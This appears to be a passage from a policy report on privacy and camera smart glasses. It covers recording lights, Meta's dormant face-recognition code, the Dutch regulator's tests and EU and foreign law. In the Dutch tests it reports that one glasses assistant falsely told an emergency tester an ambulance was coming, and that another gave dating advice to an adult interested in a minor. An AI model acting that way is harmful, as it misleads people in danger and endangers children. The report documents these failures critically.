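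A better test would use people who do not know what the light means or that they should look for it. An investigator watching for a flash will see it far more often than a passenger reading a newspaper. Researchers could place people one, three and five metres from the glasses, indoors and outdoors, and count how many notice that someone is filming.

### Covering the light

Meta's glasses are supposed to disable the camera when something covers the recording light, but the Hamburg investigators managed to cover it and keep recording. In July, Meta had announced an update for its second-generation glasses that shuts off the camera if they detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) describes another update in late August, which makes the glasses check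 the light throughout a recording instead of only at the start.

That update works, according to an independent test covered in TechRadar's *Testing confirms Meta Glasses' new firmware fixes the 'covering the light' exploit*. One of Hamburg's criticisms was therefore already becoming outdated when it was published. Hamburg had also found that the sensor did not detect every kind of cover, and more frequent checks may not fix that.

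Meta may be about to drop the privacy light from some future glasses. *Meta Just Locked Down the Privacy Light* (Reeves, 2026) relays a Financial Times report about a prototype that photographs the wearer's surroundings every few seconds. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that Meta had no plan to turn on a light. There is some logic to this, since a light that flashed every few seconds all day would drain the battery and soon mean little to anyone nearby, but bystanders would get no warning from the device that takes the most pictures.

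### Why a light does not reduce the data

Even if the light worked perfectly and everyone on the bus noticed it, the glasses would still record the same faces and send the same file to the same server. A recording light is a transparency measure because it tells people that data is being collected, but minimisation requires limiting what the device collects. The GDPR lists transparency and minimisation as separate duties, in Articles 5(1)(a) and 5(1)(c), so a company cannot make up for an unnecessary recording by announcing it.

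A light on camera glasses can indirectly reduce how much data they collect. Someone who sees it may turn away, leave or ask the wearer to stop, and a wearer who knows that others can see it may take fewer pictures. These effects all depend on bystanders noticing the light, understanding it and having somewhere else to go, which a passenger on a crowded bus may not have.

The Hamburg authority thinks that even a visible light gives people too little information. According to the report, as quoted by Reuter, wearers would have to do more, such as display a pictogram or speak to the people around them. Bystanders can learn from the light that a camera is on, but not that a picture may go to an AI company or help to train a model.

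A shutter over the lens informs bystanders and blocks the picture. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues describe PrivacEye, a research system that automatically closes a mechanical shutter when the wearer's eye movements suggest a private situation. It would protect people even if the wearer forgot about the camera, but it has to analyse the wearer's eye movements.

### What wearers and bystanders want from notice

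In the *Mind the Gap* survey, bystanders wanted more control than wearers were willing to give them. Wang and colleagues asked wearers how willing they would be to give five kinds of information and take five kinds of protective measure, and asked bystanders how much of each they expected. The two groups' differences on data sharing and prior consent were statistically significant (p < 0.01) and were larger in sensitive places.

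The gap may be wider in practice. A wearer can easily tick a box saying that she would warn people, but in a café she would have to interrupt strangers to do it. Many bystanders who say they would defend themselves would probably just feel uncomfortable and say nothing. All of the participants were in China, and norms may differ elsewhere.

The researchers then looked for technology that could satisfy both sides. They interviewed 20 people in pairs, bringing together researchers who study how people use computers and experienced users of the glasses. The participants rated twelve privacy technologies for effectiveness, ease of use, transparency and social acceptability. Four conflicts emerged:

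- A signal strong enough for bystanders to notice also disrupts the social situation. A loud beep before every photo would inform the whole café and annoy it.
- A tool that lets bystanders refuse also makes them responsible for defending themselves, for example by carrying a tag.
- Automatic protection works without anyone's effort but takes control away from the user.
- Holding people accountable requires them to identify themselves, which costs them some of their own privacy.

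Twenty participants are too few to rank the twelve technologies with much confidence, but the conflicts also appear in the systems described earlier. BLINDSPOT gives control only to bystanders who know the signal, and Cardea would need to recognise everyone's face to respect one person's objection.

Wang and colleagues point out that lights work only if bystanders stay alert. They fail for someone who is distracted, facing the other way or unable to see them. Earlier studies found that people prefer a combination of signals in sensitive settings, and researchers have proposed adding sounds and notifications on nearby phones. Phone notifications could reach a blind bystander, but the glasses would have to broadcast a signal to every phone in range. Unless that signal changed regularly, those phones could use it to track the wearer.

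The researchers propose varying the protection with the setting, which matches what the participants wanted. The glasses would then have to detect the setting without using the camera, because identifying a changing room from a photograph would mean taking the kind of picture the protection is meant to prevent. They would need a coarser source, such as a radio beacon at the door.

### Face-recognition code in Meta's app

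The Hamburg investigators found a database on the test phone with four empty tables called "face", "face_group", "face_low_confidence_pair" and "face_to_face_group". The names suggest software that groups pictures of the same person and records doubtful matches. The empty tables show that programmers prepared for such a feature, but not that anybody has used it. The authority found no evidence that the glasses were identifying people.

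On 4 June 2026, an outside security researcher who publishes as Buchodi released an analysis of the same app. According to Space Daily's *Meta's smart glasses companion app was downloaded more than 50 million times* (2026), version 273.0.0.21 for Android contained a complete but dormant facial recognition system, including a biometric database and three AI models that ran on the phone. The system could detect a face, turn it into a biometric fingerprint and show the notification "Person Recognized".

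The magazine WIRED published its own analysis the same day. *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* reports that Meta added the feature, called NameTag internally, over several updates in 2026 while publicly saying that it was still "thinking through" face recognition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation wrote that its Threat Lab had confirmed the findings through static analysis, which means reading a program's code without running it. This method can show what the software is built to do, but not whether Meta ever switched the feature on for anyone.

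Meta removed the code on 5 June, the day after WIRED's report. WIRED compared the app's old and new versions and found that several code libraries named for face recognition were gone. PPC Land, summarising the Hamburg report, instead says that people could manually trigger the function to identify someone the glasses had seen before, until Meta changed the software in late June. The earlier date is more reliable because WIRED and EFF both examined the new version. It is less clear whether anyone could have used the function, since WIRED describes the parts as unactivated.

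Meta's replies are hard to reconcile. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had said the software "does not exist". Its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, later told WIRED that the feature was purely exploratory (Ars Technica, *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code*, 2026). But Meta had put the feature on more than 50 million phones, which a company doesn't usually need to do to explore a feature it may never release.

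NameTag also shows the problem with treating local processing as sufficient. Its models ran on the phone, so the wearer could in principle have learned a stranger's name without any picture reaching Meta. But outsiders such as Buchodi could find and examine the code only because it was on phones rather than on Meta's servers.

### The Dutch tests of six models

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published its study on 19 November 2026. The AP examined six models and tested two of them at length in simulated situations where people's safety was at stake. It did not name the models because they were only a sample, according to Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026).

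The recording lights also performed poorly in this test. Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026) reports that the lights on almost all the models were hard to see and easy to cover, and that most of the glasses kept filming with the light covered, although their manufacturers had said this was impossible. Weak recording lights are therefore not limited to one company's design.

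The AI functions sent data to external servers, mostly outside the EU. The AP found that users get too little information about which AI models process their data and which companies receive it. It is hard to judge whether a recipient needs a picture without knowing who the recipient is. A small manufacturer may rent its AI model from another company, which may run it on a third company's servers, and a photo of a kitchen could pass through all three.

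Several models also had serious security flaws. Someone nearby could have connected to the glasses without permission, looked at recordings or even operated the camera. Such a flaw defeats every method of limiting when a camera records, because those methods depend on the wearer controlling it. A neighbour could switch on the camera in the home of a wearer who never takes pictures there.

The errors in the safety tests were alarming. When a tester in a simulated emergency asked one pair of glasses for resuscitation advice, the assistant repeatedly said an ambulance was on its way, though nobody had called one. In another test, an assistant gave dating advice to an adult who expressed interest in a minor. The glasses also made mistakes with medicine leaflets, extreme weather warnings and toy safety labels.

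These mistakes matter for data minimisation as well as safety. A company may argue that it needs a full picture and a large model on a server because a cropped picture or a smaller model would be less reliable. That argument is weaker if the large model gets the medicine leaflet wrong anyway. Sending less might still be unsafe, though, because some of the errors may have come from pictures that were already too poor to read. The AP's results do not show which errors came from the pictures and which from the model. Testing the same model on a clean scan of the leaflet could separate the two.

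The AP advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now. It accepted that the glasses can be valuable for people with poor eyesight or low literacy, but noted that these users especially need reliable answers. It also advised venue owners to ban the glasses in their house rules, and told manufacturers to make recording visible, explain where data goes and secure their products.

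The digital rights group Bits of Freedom thought this too weak. In the title of its response, *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), it complains that the regulator is leaving "peeping glasses" on the market despite the risks. According to Leudal.nieuws.nl, the AP's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, argued that banning everything gains some time but cannot last, and that society has to learn to deal with such products. Whether or not a ban is justified, withholding the names was a mistake, because shoppers cannot tell which models a neighbour could take over, and no manufacturer has to answer in public for a claim about its light that the AP found to be false.

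### What outsiders can check

Investigators can establish quite a lot without a company's help, but each method has a blind spot:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Using the glasses | What activates them and when the light comes on | Pictures taken without any outward sign |
| Taking them apart | Which sensors they contain | The contents of a chip that nobody can read |
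| Intercepting traffic | When the app contacts a server and how much it sends | The contents, if encryption holds |
| Reading the app's code and files | Features the company has prepared and data on the phone | Anything that happens only on a server |
| Requesting account data | What the company says it holds about the user | Copies it leaves out, and most data about bystanders |

The last method hardly works for the people who need it most. A wearer can download her data from her account, but her husband has no account that holds his half of the conversation. To find every picture of him, Meta would have to search its archive for his face, using biometric data about him and everyone else in the pictures.

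Encryption hides the contents of an upload but not its approximate size. An upload of a few kilobytes cannot contain a sharp 12-megapixel photo. If a manufacturer promised to crop every picture to the expiry date on a medicine box, an investigator could test the promise by measuring uploads. The manufacturer would have to explain a large upload, though its size alone would not prove that the glasses had sent images of faces.

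An investigator could also place a letter with an invented name beside the medicine box, ask for the expiry date, then cover the letter and ask what name was on it. A correct answer would show that the system had kept more of the scene than the first question required. A wrong answer would be inconclusive, because the server might have the name even if the model failed to read it or refused to repeat it.

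Even a thorough test applies only to the software the investigators examined. The Hamburg authority did at least part of its work in autumn 2025, before Meta added the NameTag code that WIRED found. The authority took most of a year to complete its report, but an update can add a feature overnight or remove one the day after a journalist finds it. A single inspection before a product goes on sale would miss most of these changes. Automatically comparing each new version of the app would catch at least the changes on the phone.

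These methods cannot show most of what happens on the server. An outsider cannot verify how long Meta keeps a recording, how many reviewers hear it or whether deleting it removes every copy. Data protection authorities can legally demand documents and inspect a company's equipment, which would answer such questions better than another teardown.

Meta has responded to outside criticism mainly with updates. In 2026 it added the button that deletes all chats, improved the checks on the light and removed the face-recognition code. All three changes are worthwhile and concern things an outsider can see by wearing the glasses or opening the app. Apple and Google already let users of their sealed servers see which requests a device has sent. If Meta's app also showed the exact picture sent with each request, the woman in the kitchen could check whether her husband was in it.

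## What privacy-by-design law requires

Article 25 of the GDPR requires a company to build data protection into a system while deciding how it will work. A company designing camera glasses should therefore settle before launch whether its server needs to receive images of people near the wearer, such as a husband at the kitchen table. But Article 25 applies to controllers, and a device's manufacturer is not always a controller. The EU has since adopted product rules that apply to manufacturers directly, and one of them repeats the GDPR's data minimisation rule almost word for word.

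### Measures by design

Article 25(1) of the GDPR requires the controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that put principles such as data minimisation into practice. The duty starts when the controller chooses how to process the data and lasts as long as the processing does. In choosing its measures, the controller must consider the state of the art, the cost of implementation, the risks to people, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

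The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) explain what authorities expect. The duty covers controllers of every size and systems that predate the GDPR. Controllers can choose their own techniques, but they must be able to prove that these work for their own processing, for example by reporting the rate of false positives. A suitable figure for a wake phrase would be false activations per hour, and for redaction software it could be the share of unnecessary items that stay visible.

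In the guidelines, "state of the art" means the most effective technology on the market for the purpose. QGVM is still a research method, so a manufacturer could probably argue that it does not count yet. The manufacturer could not argue this about checking a wake phrase on the device, which Apple does, or deleting voice recordings straight after processing, which Meta offers on Ray-Ban Stories. When one manufacturer starts selling a better method, its competitors have to consider it, and a measure that was once good enough may no longer be sufficient.

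Cost includes staff time and other resources, so the energy redaction uses from a small battery would presumably count. A company may choose the cheaper of two effective measures, but it may not use cost as a reason to go without an effective measure, because the EDPB expects the processing to comply with the principles "independent of cost".

The guidelines list unpredictable processing and difficulty in exercising one's rights among the characteristics a controller should take into account. Both apply to camera glasses, since nobody can predict what will be in the frame and bystanders rarely know whom to contact. The controller must assess the risks case by case, even if it follows an industry standard, and repeat the assessment as technology and risks change, for example when an update lets the glasses take pictures automatically.

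### The stricter rule on defaults

Article 25(2) requires that, by default, a controller process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. Unlike Article 25(1), it does not mention cost or the state of the art. The EDPB still considers those factors relevant to the design of default settings, so a company can probably choose the cheapest way to provide a protective default. It cannot, however, keep an intrusive default on the grounds that changing it would be expensive.

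A default is whatever the factory has preset. According to the EDPB's *Data protection by design & by default* (2026), a short summary for businesses, users should have to do something to increase the processing, never to reduce it. The rule has four dimensions:

- The amount of data includes the level of detail as well as the volume. If a coarse picture is enough to tell a mug from a medicine box, the glasses should not send a sharp one.
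- The extent of processing covers what the company does with the data and how often. Needing a photo to read a letter does not entitle the company to analyse the faces in it.
- The storage period should end automatically. Once the purpose no longer requires the data, the system should delete or anonymise them without waiting for a request.
- Accessibility concerns who can see the data. Only staff who need a recording should have access to it, and the company may not make it available to an indefinite number of people "without the individual's intervention".

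In the last rule, "the individual" means the person the data are about. If glasses offered public livestreaming as a preset, the wearer tapping a button would not count as an intervention by the people in the stream.

Meta's practice of storing voice recordings for up to a year by default is hard to reconcile with Article 25(2) if the purpose is to answer a question. Meta would reply that improving its products is a separate purpose, for which storage is necessary. The rule is weak here because Article 25(2) limits the data for each purpose but does not specify which purposes a company may enable by default. Which purposes it may enable depends partly on the legal basis. The examples in the EDPB summary support an opt-in. For instance, a company that uses someone's location to find the nearest shop should not also use it for personalised advertising unless the person agrees.

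A company that builds on someone else's software must also check that software's default settings. Under the EDPB guidelines, the controller should switch off any function that has no legal basis or does not fit the intended purpose. A small glasses company that rents an AI model would have to find out whether the supplier logs pictures or trains on them, and turn off whichever of these it cannot justify.

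Authorities can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching Article 25. The limits are twice as high for breaching the principles in Article 5. A regulator that finds unnecessary images of faces on a server can treat storing them as a breach of both articles.

### When a company needs an impact assessment

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to pose a high risk to people. It requires one in particular for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, large-scale processing of sensitive data such as health data, and large-scale systematic monitoring of public places.

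Most camera glasses do not clearly fit any of these. A wearer who asks about a bus timetable takes a single picture at an irregular moment, which is hardly systematic monitoring. Glasses that photographed their surroundings every few seconds would come much closer. But the list is not complete. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party published nine criteria for high risk, including new technology, large scale, sensitive data and vulnerable people. The EDPB later endorsed them, and processing that meets two of them will usually need an assessment. A company that receives pictures from millions of glasses meets at least the first two, and its pictures will eventually include children and clinic letters.

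Employers may need their own assessment. The Working Party counts employees as vulnerable because they cannot easily refuse their employer, so a warehouse that issues camera glasses to its pickers would probably meet two criteria as well.

The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks and set out measures against them. If a high risk remains, the company must consult its data protection authority before it starts the processing. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people affected. A manufacturer could do this by asking bystanders as well as wearers, much as Wang and colleagues did.

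A good assessment would show what the glasses upload when someone asks about a letter, which encryption prevented the Hamburg investigators from finding out. But the GDPR does not require companies to publish their assessments, so a buyer or bystander usually has to rely on an authority to request one and check it.

### From the data path to evidence

Article 25 leaves the choice of measures to the controller. The text below describes what a careful company could do at each of the six steps and how it could prove that each measure works. Some of these controls are already on sale, and others have worked only in research.

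| Step | Technical control | Duty it serves | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | A button, or a wake phrase that the device checks before it uploads anything | Data minimisation; amount of data by default | False activations per hour during ordinary conversation and television, and the number that led to an upload |
| 2. Capture | One picture per request, with no more resolution, width of view or sound than the task needs | Adequacy and data minimisation; level of detail by default | Task accuracy at several settings, with a reason for not choosing the next lower one |
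| 3. Redaction | Cropping to the item in question and hiding unnecessary faces and text | Data minimisation by design | Share of unnecessary faces and text that an attacker can recover, including from pairs of questions about the same picture |
| 4. Upload | A local model where it is reliable enough, otherwise a crop sent to a sealed server | Data minimisation and security; accessibility by default | Measurements of upload size, attestation records, and a log that shows users each picture sent |
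| 5. Storage | Automatic deletion after the answer, with one identifier linking every copy | Storage limitation; storage period by default | Test recordings that the company later searches for in logs, transcripts and backups |
| 6. Reuse | Training and human review off by default, with a separate choice for each clip | Purpose limitation; extent of processing and accessibility by default | A record linking each training item to the wearer's choice and to a legal basis for everyone in it |

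Companies are probably least familiar with the evidence for the second step. They routinely test whether a camera is good enough, but to show that a picture contains no more than necessary, they also have to degrade the picture until the assistant fails. This is the same kind of test as choosing $\alpha$, the tolerable loss of quality, and then looking for the smallest dataset that stays within it.

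The last cell is the hardest to fill because the wearer's choice does not give the company a legal basis for using her husband's face. If the company cannot find a legal basis, it has to remove him from the clip or leave the clip out.

### Why Article 25 can miss the manufacturer

Meta is a controller for the pictures it receives because it decides what happens to them. A company that sells glasses with a memory card, or with an AI model that runs entirely on the wearer's phone, may never receive any pictures and may have no part in the processing after the sale. In that case, Article 25 does not bind the company, even though it chose the camera, the light and every default setting.

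Under Recital 78 of the GDPR, producers "should be encouraged" to consider data protection when they design products, and the EDPB describes its guidelines only as useful to them. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), the legal scholar Lee Bygrave called Article 25 a "qualified duty" on controllers and predicted that its flaws would limit its influence on how engineers develop systems.

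In theory, customers pass the privacy-by-design duty on to manufacturers. A hospital that buys camera glasses for its surgeons is a controller, and the EDPB advises organisations to demand guarantees from their suppliers. If the hospital is buying 500 pairs, it can insist on local storage. Someone buying one pair for herself cannot negotiate, and under the household exemption she may have no GDPR duties to pass on.

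Running the whole model on the phone is the best way to keep pictures from the company, but it can also mean that Article 25 applies to nobody. The wearer who used a local model to recognise the woman on the train might be outside the GDPR as a private person, and so might the manufacturer, because it never handled the data.

### Tesla's Sentry Mode

A Dutch case about Tesla's Sentry Mode shows both this gap and how much a default can matter. Sentry Mode uses four cameras on the outside of a parked car to guard against theft and vandalism. When the Dutch data protection authority investigated it, a car with Sentry Mode switched on filmed everyone who came near and saved an hour of footage at a time. The authority pointed out that a Tesla parked outside someone's window could record what they did at home.

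During the investigation, Tesla changed the function through a software update. The authority announced the result in February 2023:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Movement near the car | Someone touching the car |
| First response | The car films | The owner gets an alert on their phone, and the car films only if the owner has enabled it |
| Footage saved | One hour | At most ten minutes |
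| Notice to passers-by | Little sign of filming | Headlights flash |

The first three changes reduce the data, while the fourth only notifies people of the recording. Walking past the car without touching it no longer triggers a recording. Cutting the footage from an hour to ten minutes removes most of the people who had nothing to do with the incident, but is still ample to show who scratched the door.

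The authority did not fine Tesla, because it concluded that the car's owner, not Tesla, was legally responsible for the footage. Tesla therefore had no liability for a default it controlled, and the owners who were liable had probably never thought about it. Tesla changed the default anyway. An investigation can evidently lead a manufacturer to change a default even where the law does not clearly bind it. But a less well-known company with fewer customers might not have made the change, and the authority had no power to order it.

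The change also reached cars that Tesla had already sold. Owners can still switch the cameras back on, and a passer-by cannot tell whether they are on until the headlights flash. Camera glasses also get regular updates, so a manufacturer could move them to a more protective default as quickly as Tesla did.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for almost all hardware and software with a data connection, and it applies to manufacturers whether or not they are data controllers. Annex I requires products to process only data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the product's intended purpose. The wording comes from Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, but the requirement covers all data, not just personal data. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang,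 2025) lists data minimisation, data erasure and security testing among the points where the two laws overlap.

The requirement will apply from 11 December 2027. It could close much of the gap for glasses that run everything locally, because manufacturers would have to justify what their product processes even if they never receive a picture. But the requirement has several limits.

The most important difference between the data minimisation rules in the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act is the purpose for which the data must be necessary. Under the GDPR, it is the purpose of the processing, which can be as narrow as reading one expiry date. Under the Act, it is the intended purpose of the product, which the manufacturer defines. If smart glasses are meant to answer any question about the wearer's surroundings, almost any picture of those surroundings may look necessary. The manufacturer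 must at least state the intended purpose in the instructions, so an investigator can compare it with what the glasses do. The Act's requirement also applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment", which may lead manufacturers to focus on hackers and overlook the privacy of the people in the pictures.

The Act covers a manufacturer's servers only as far as the product needs them to work. It would apply when glasses upload a recording of a letter for an AI model to read, but presumably not when the manufacturer stores that recording for a year to train its next model, since the glasses work without the storage. The Act also excludes cloud services that another company developed independently, which could include the rented AI model used by a cheap pair of glasses. The GDPR still applies to both the stored recording and the cloud service.

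Older products are mostly exempt. Glasses that reached the EU market before the start date have to comply only if the manufacturer later makes a "substantial modification". An update can count as one if it changes the product's purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, changes the nature of the hazard, or raises the cybersecurity risk. Adding face recognition to glasses from 2025 might qualify. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to use the first assessment to list every feature they might add later, although adding one that raises the risk could still count as a substantial modification. New units of an old model are not exempt, because the requirements apply to each unit when it reaches the market.

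Most manufacturers will be able to assess their own products, according to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026). Fines under the Act go up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, slightly more than for a breach of Article 25 of the GDPR. National authorities can also take a product off the market, which a large company may fear more than the fine.

One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If a neighbour used one of the flaws in the Dutch tests to operate a camera in someone's home, the manufacturer would have to report this once it found out. The duty does not cover a flaw that researchers have found but nobody has exploited.

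The Act does not apply to cars that go through EU type approval, which have their own security rules, so it would not have covered Sentry Mode. It may still help data protection authorities indirectly, because Recital 32 says they should have access to information held under the Act that is relevant to their work. Technical documents showing what a product uploads would have spared the Hamburg investigators much guesswork.

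### Radio equipment and access to the device

EU radio equipment rules fill part of the gap until December 2027. Since 1 August 2025, devices that connect to the internet by radio, including wearables, have needed safeguards for personal data before a manufacturer may sell them in the EU. However, the Radio Equipment Directive protects the data and privacy of "the user and of the subscriber" and does not mention anyone else. A manufacturer that secures the wearer's account could therefore send images of bystanders' faces to a server without breaching this rule.

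The European Union designed the Cyber Resilience Act to include all the elements of these radio requirements, and expects the Commission to repeal or amend the older rules as the Act takes over. Bystanders should benefit, because the data minimisation requirement in the Act's Annex I is not limited to the user's data.

Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, a company also needs the user's consent to store information on a connected device or read information stored there, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The CNIL compendium confirms that smart glasses count as such devices. The rule could limit the diagnostic data that Meta's app sends, but it protects the device's owner rather than strangers who appear in photos.

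### Germany's ban on disguised cameras

Section 8 of the TDDDG, Germany's law on privacy in telecommunications and digital services, bans devices that look like everyday objects and are both suited to and intended for secretly recording sound or pictures. The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) enforces the ban.

The Bundesnetzagentur has warned about smart glasses for years. Bundesnetzagentur (2023) states that they are not allowed unless a light or sound sufficiently alerts people to a recording. Under its two-part test, a smart product is banned if it can record without people noticing and can also send the recording wirelessly to another device. Bundesnetzagentur (2024) applies the same test to robot vacuum cleaners, doorbells and pet feeders. A vacuum cleaner that sends pictures to its owner's phone is illegal unless it signals that it is recording.

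In August 2026, HateAid, a Berlin organisation that supports victims of digital violence, filed a criminal complaint with the cybercrime prosecutors in Frankfurt over Meta's camera glasses. HateAid's *Big Brother is watching* (2026) names the managers of Meta's Irish subsidiary, Ray-Ban and Oakley, and four retailers: Fielmann, Apollo-Optik, Mister Spex and MediaMarkt. HateAid argues that selling the glasses is itself an offence. According to Notebookcheck, HateAid says it is almost impossible to tell the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta from the version without a camera. HateAid wants a sales ban, and would allow such glasses only if they had clear markings (such as a coloured camera), protection against tampering, and limits on recording like those for dashcams.

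The Federal Network Agency disagrees. Nicolaus reports that the agency told the news organisation CORRECTIV it had looked at several models from various distances and in different light, and that an uninvolved person could clearly tell that a recording was being made from up to five metres away. It refused to show CORRECTIV its record of the inspection and has no plans to publish it. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said he could understand the decision in the abstract but could have imagined a different result. Outsiders cannot tell why the two reached opposite conclusions about the lamp, because Hamburg did not state its distances and the agency will not release its record.

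HateAid's case seems strongest for the glasses' Meta AI function, which the dispute has largely overlooked. Hamburg found that the light on the second-generation glasses stays off when the wearer asks Meta AI about the surroundings, and the picture goes to Meta's servers. By the agency's own description, that is both a recording people cannot notice and a wireless transmission. Testing only ordinary photos and videos would not have revealed this.

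Meta can still reasonably argue that its glasses are not "intended" for secret filming. It fitted a light and enlarged it after the Irish authority criticised the 2021 model, which suggests that it does not want customers to film in secret. Courts also tend to read criminal offences narrowly. But if Meta deliberately keeps the light off when users ask the AI questions, the defence is weaker for that function than for video.

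Political pressure has continued. In September, Nicolaus (2026) reported in *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche* that members of the federal parliament had criticised the agency's refusal to ban the glasses. A month earlier, Koever (2026) had predicted in *Kann man Überwachungsbrillen verbieten?* that the authorities would not stop sales for now.

Section 8 prohibits only secrecy, so glasses that clearly signalled every recording would comply no matter how much data they uploaded.

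### Rules outside the EU

China has the most specific rules on how much a sensor should record. Its provisions on vehicle data, which five government bodies issued for trial implementation, took effect on 1 October 2021. They call on companies to process data inside the vehicle unless sending it out is really necessary, and to leave collection off by default at the start of each drive unless the driver has chosen otherwise. The range and resolution of cameras and radar should match the accuracy that the function needs. If a company cannot get consent from people filmed outside the car, it must anonymise any footage of them that it sends out, for example by deleting images that identify them or masking their faces.

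The rule on resolution is close to what an engineer would want from Article 25, and a similar rule for glasses would deal with the sharp 12-megapixel photo of a medicine box. The provisions require footage to be anonymised, but they only "advocate" the principles on local processing, defaults and resolution. They also apply only to vehicles.

An amendment to South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act that took effect on 15 September 2023 added rules for mobile cameras. Article 25-2 covers cameras that are worn, carried or mounted on something that moves, and the accompanying decree mentions glasses. Anyone who operates such a camera for business in a public place may film people only on certain grounds, one of which is that the operator has clearly indicated the filming and the person has not refused. The operator must signal the filming with a light, sound or sign, and may not film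 in places such as changing rooms except in emergencies.

The Korean rule gives bystanders a right to refuse on the spot, which the GDPR does not do explicitly. But a bystander who doesn't notice the light won't refuse, so the rule has the same weakness as the recording light on Meta's glasses. The rule also doesn't cover private wearers, who make up most of the market.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act goes further than most US state privacy laws. It took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies to processing from 1 April 2026. A company may collect only the personal data that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service "requested by the consumer to whom the data pertains". It may collect sensitive data, such as biometric and health data, only when strictly necessary, and may not sell them.

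Taken literally, the quoted phrase would bar the company from collecting the husband's picture through camera glasses in the kitchen, because he has not requested any product or service that could make the picture necessary. Legislators were probably thinking of customers, not people in the background, and a court might avoid a reading that outlawed most cameras with a cloud service. Still, unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the Maryland rule does not let a company justify collecting more data by describing its product more broadly.

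New Zealand has no special rule for smart glasses, but in August 2026 its Privacy Commissioner published expectations for their use. An organisation whose staff wear them may collect personal information only if it is necessary for a lawful purpose connected with its business, and should have a policy on using the glasses. The Commissioner says wearers should tell people they are recording and not rely on the recording light alone.

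New Zealand's Privacy Act has an exception for personal and domestic purposes, so private wearers will generally not breach it. The exception ends where collecting, using or sharing the information would be "highly offensive", and disabling the warning light makes that more likely. This test is more flexible than a fixed boundary between private and public use, but a wearer may not know whether the exception covers her until someone complains. Commentators have asked whether the exception should be narrower, and whether the rules do enough to make manufacturers design for privacy. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, agrees that the legal framework needs another look.

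## Who is responsible when a bystander is recorded

A stranger photographed by someone's camera glasses might hold three parties responsible: the wearer, the manufacturer and the company that runs the AI model. The GDPR places the main duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the picture, and there can be more than one. For example, the wearer decides to ask what a sign says, while the AI company decides which model reads the picture and how long to keep it. But the household exemption can free the wearer from these duties, and authorities and industry disagree about how much everyday use of camera glasses it covers.

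### The household exemption and three court cases

The GDPR does not apply to what an individual does with personal data in the course of "a purely personal or household activity" (Article 2(2)(c)), such as keeping an address book or filming a birthday at home. The exemption spares individuals from duties that suit organisations, such as writing privacy notices.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has read the exemption narrowly. Its three main cases arose under the 1995 directive, which contained the same exemption:

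- *Lindqvist* (2003): A volunteer in a Swedish parish put up web pages about her colleagues and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The court held that the exemption does not cover publishing personal data to an indefinite number of people.
- *Ryneš* (2014): After attacks on his house, a Czech man mounted a camera under the roof that also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. The recording helped the police identify two suspects, but the court held that video surveillance covering even part of a public space is not purely personal.
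- *Buivids* (2019): A Latvian man filmed police officers in their station while he was making a statement, then put the video on YouTube. The exemption did not apply, though the court left open whether the video counted as journalism, which has exceptions of its own.

*Lindqvist* and *Buivids* settle whether the household exemption covers a wearer who posts a video publicly, but not whether it covers one who takes a picture, gets an answer and shows the picture to nobody. *Ryneš* matters most for that second wearer, and lawyers can argue it both ways. Camera glasses worn in the street film public space almost all the time, whereas Mr Ryneš mainly wanted to film his own front door. But his camera was fixed in place and recorded continuously, while someone who asks about a menu takes one picture. If every picture of a public place fell outside the exemption, a tourist photographing a cathedral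 would have to give a privacy notice to everyone in the picture.

Other laws can apply to a wearer who is exempt from the GDPR. CNIL points out that under French criminal law, recording someone in a private place without consent carries a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. The right to privacy in the French Civil Code also covers public places. In September 2026, Paris prosecutors announced several investigations into the filming of women in the street without their consent, according to *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) on the commentary site SmarterArticles.

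### The EDPB's statement

According to the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026), a wearer's duties depend on how they use the glasses. A wearer is exempt if they share a photo only with a friend or relative, or use the glasses for personal translation "in a private context". A wearer who posts the photo on a public account, or uses the glasses for professional, official or political purposes, is a controller.

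The exemption does not cover companies that supply the means for private processing. The EDPB considers that an AI provider can be a controller, alone or jointly with others, when it analyses a picture that includes a bystander to answer the wearer. As a controller, the provider needs its own legal basis for processing the bystander's face. It must also inform the bystander itself and "should not rely on the users' actions" to do so.

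The EDPB's view directly challenges current practice. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that Meta's guidelines ask wearers to make it clear when they are recording and not to record in private spaces such as changing rooms. RTÉ found no suggestion that Meta would punish a wearer who ignored the guidelines. Under the EDPB's view, Meta can still give this advice but cannot treat it as its own notice to bystanders.

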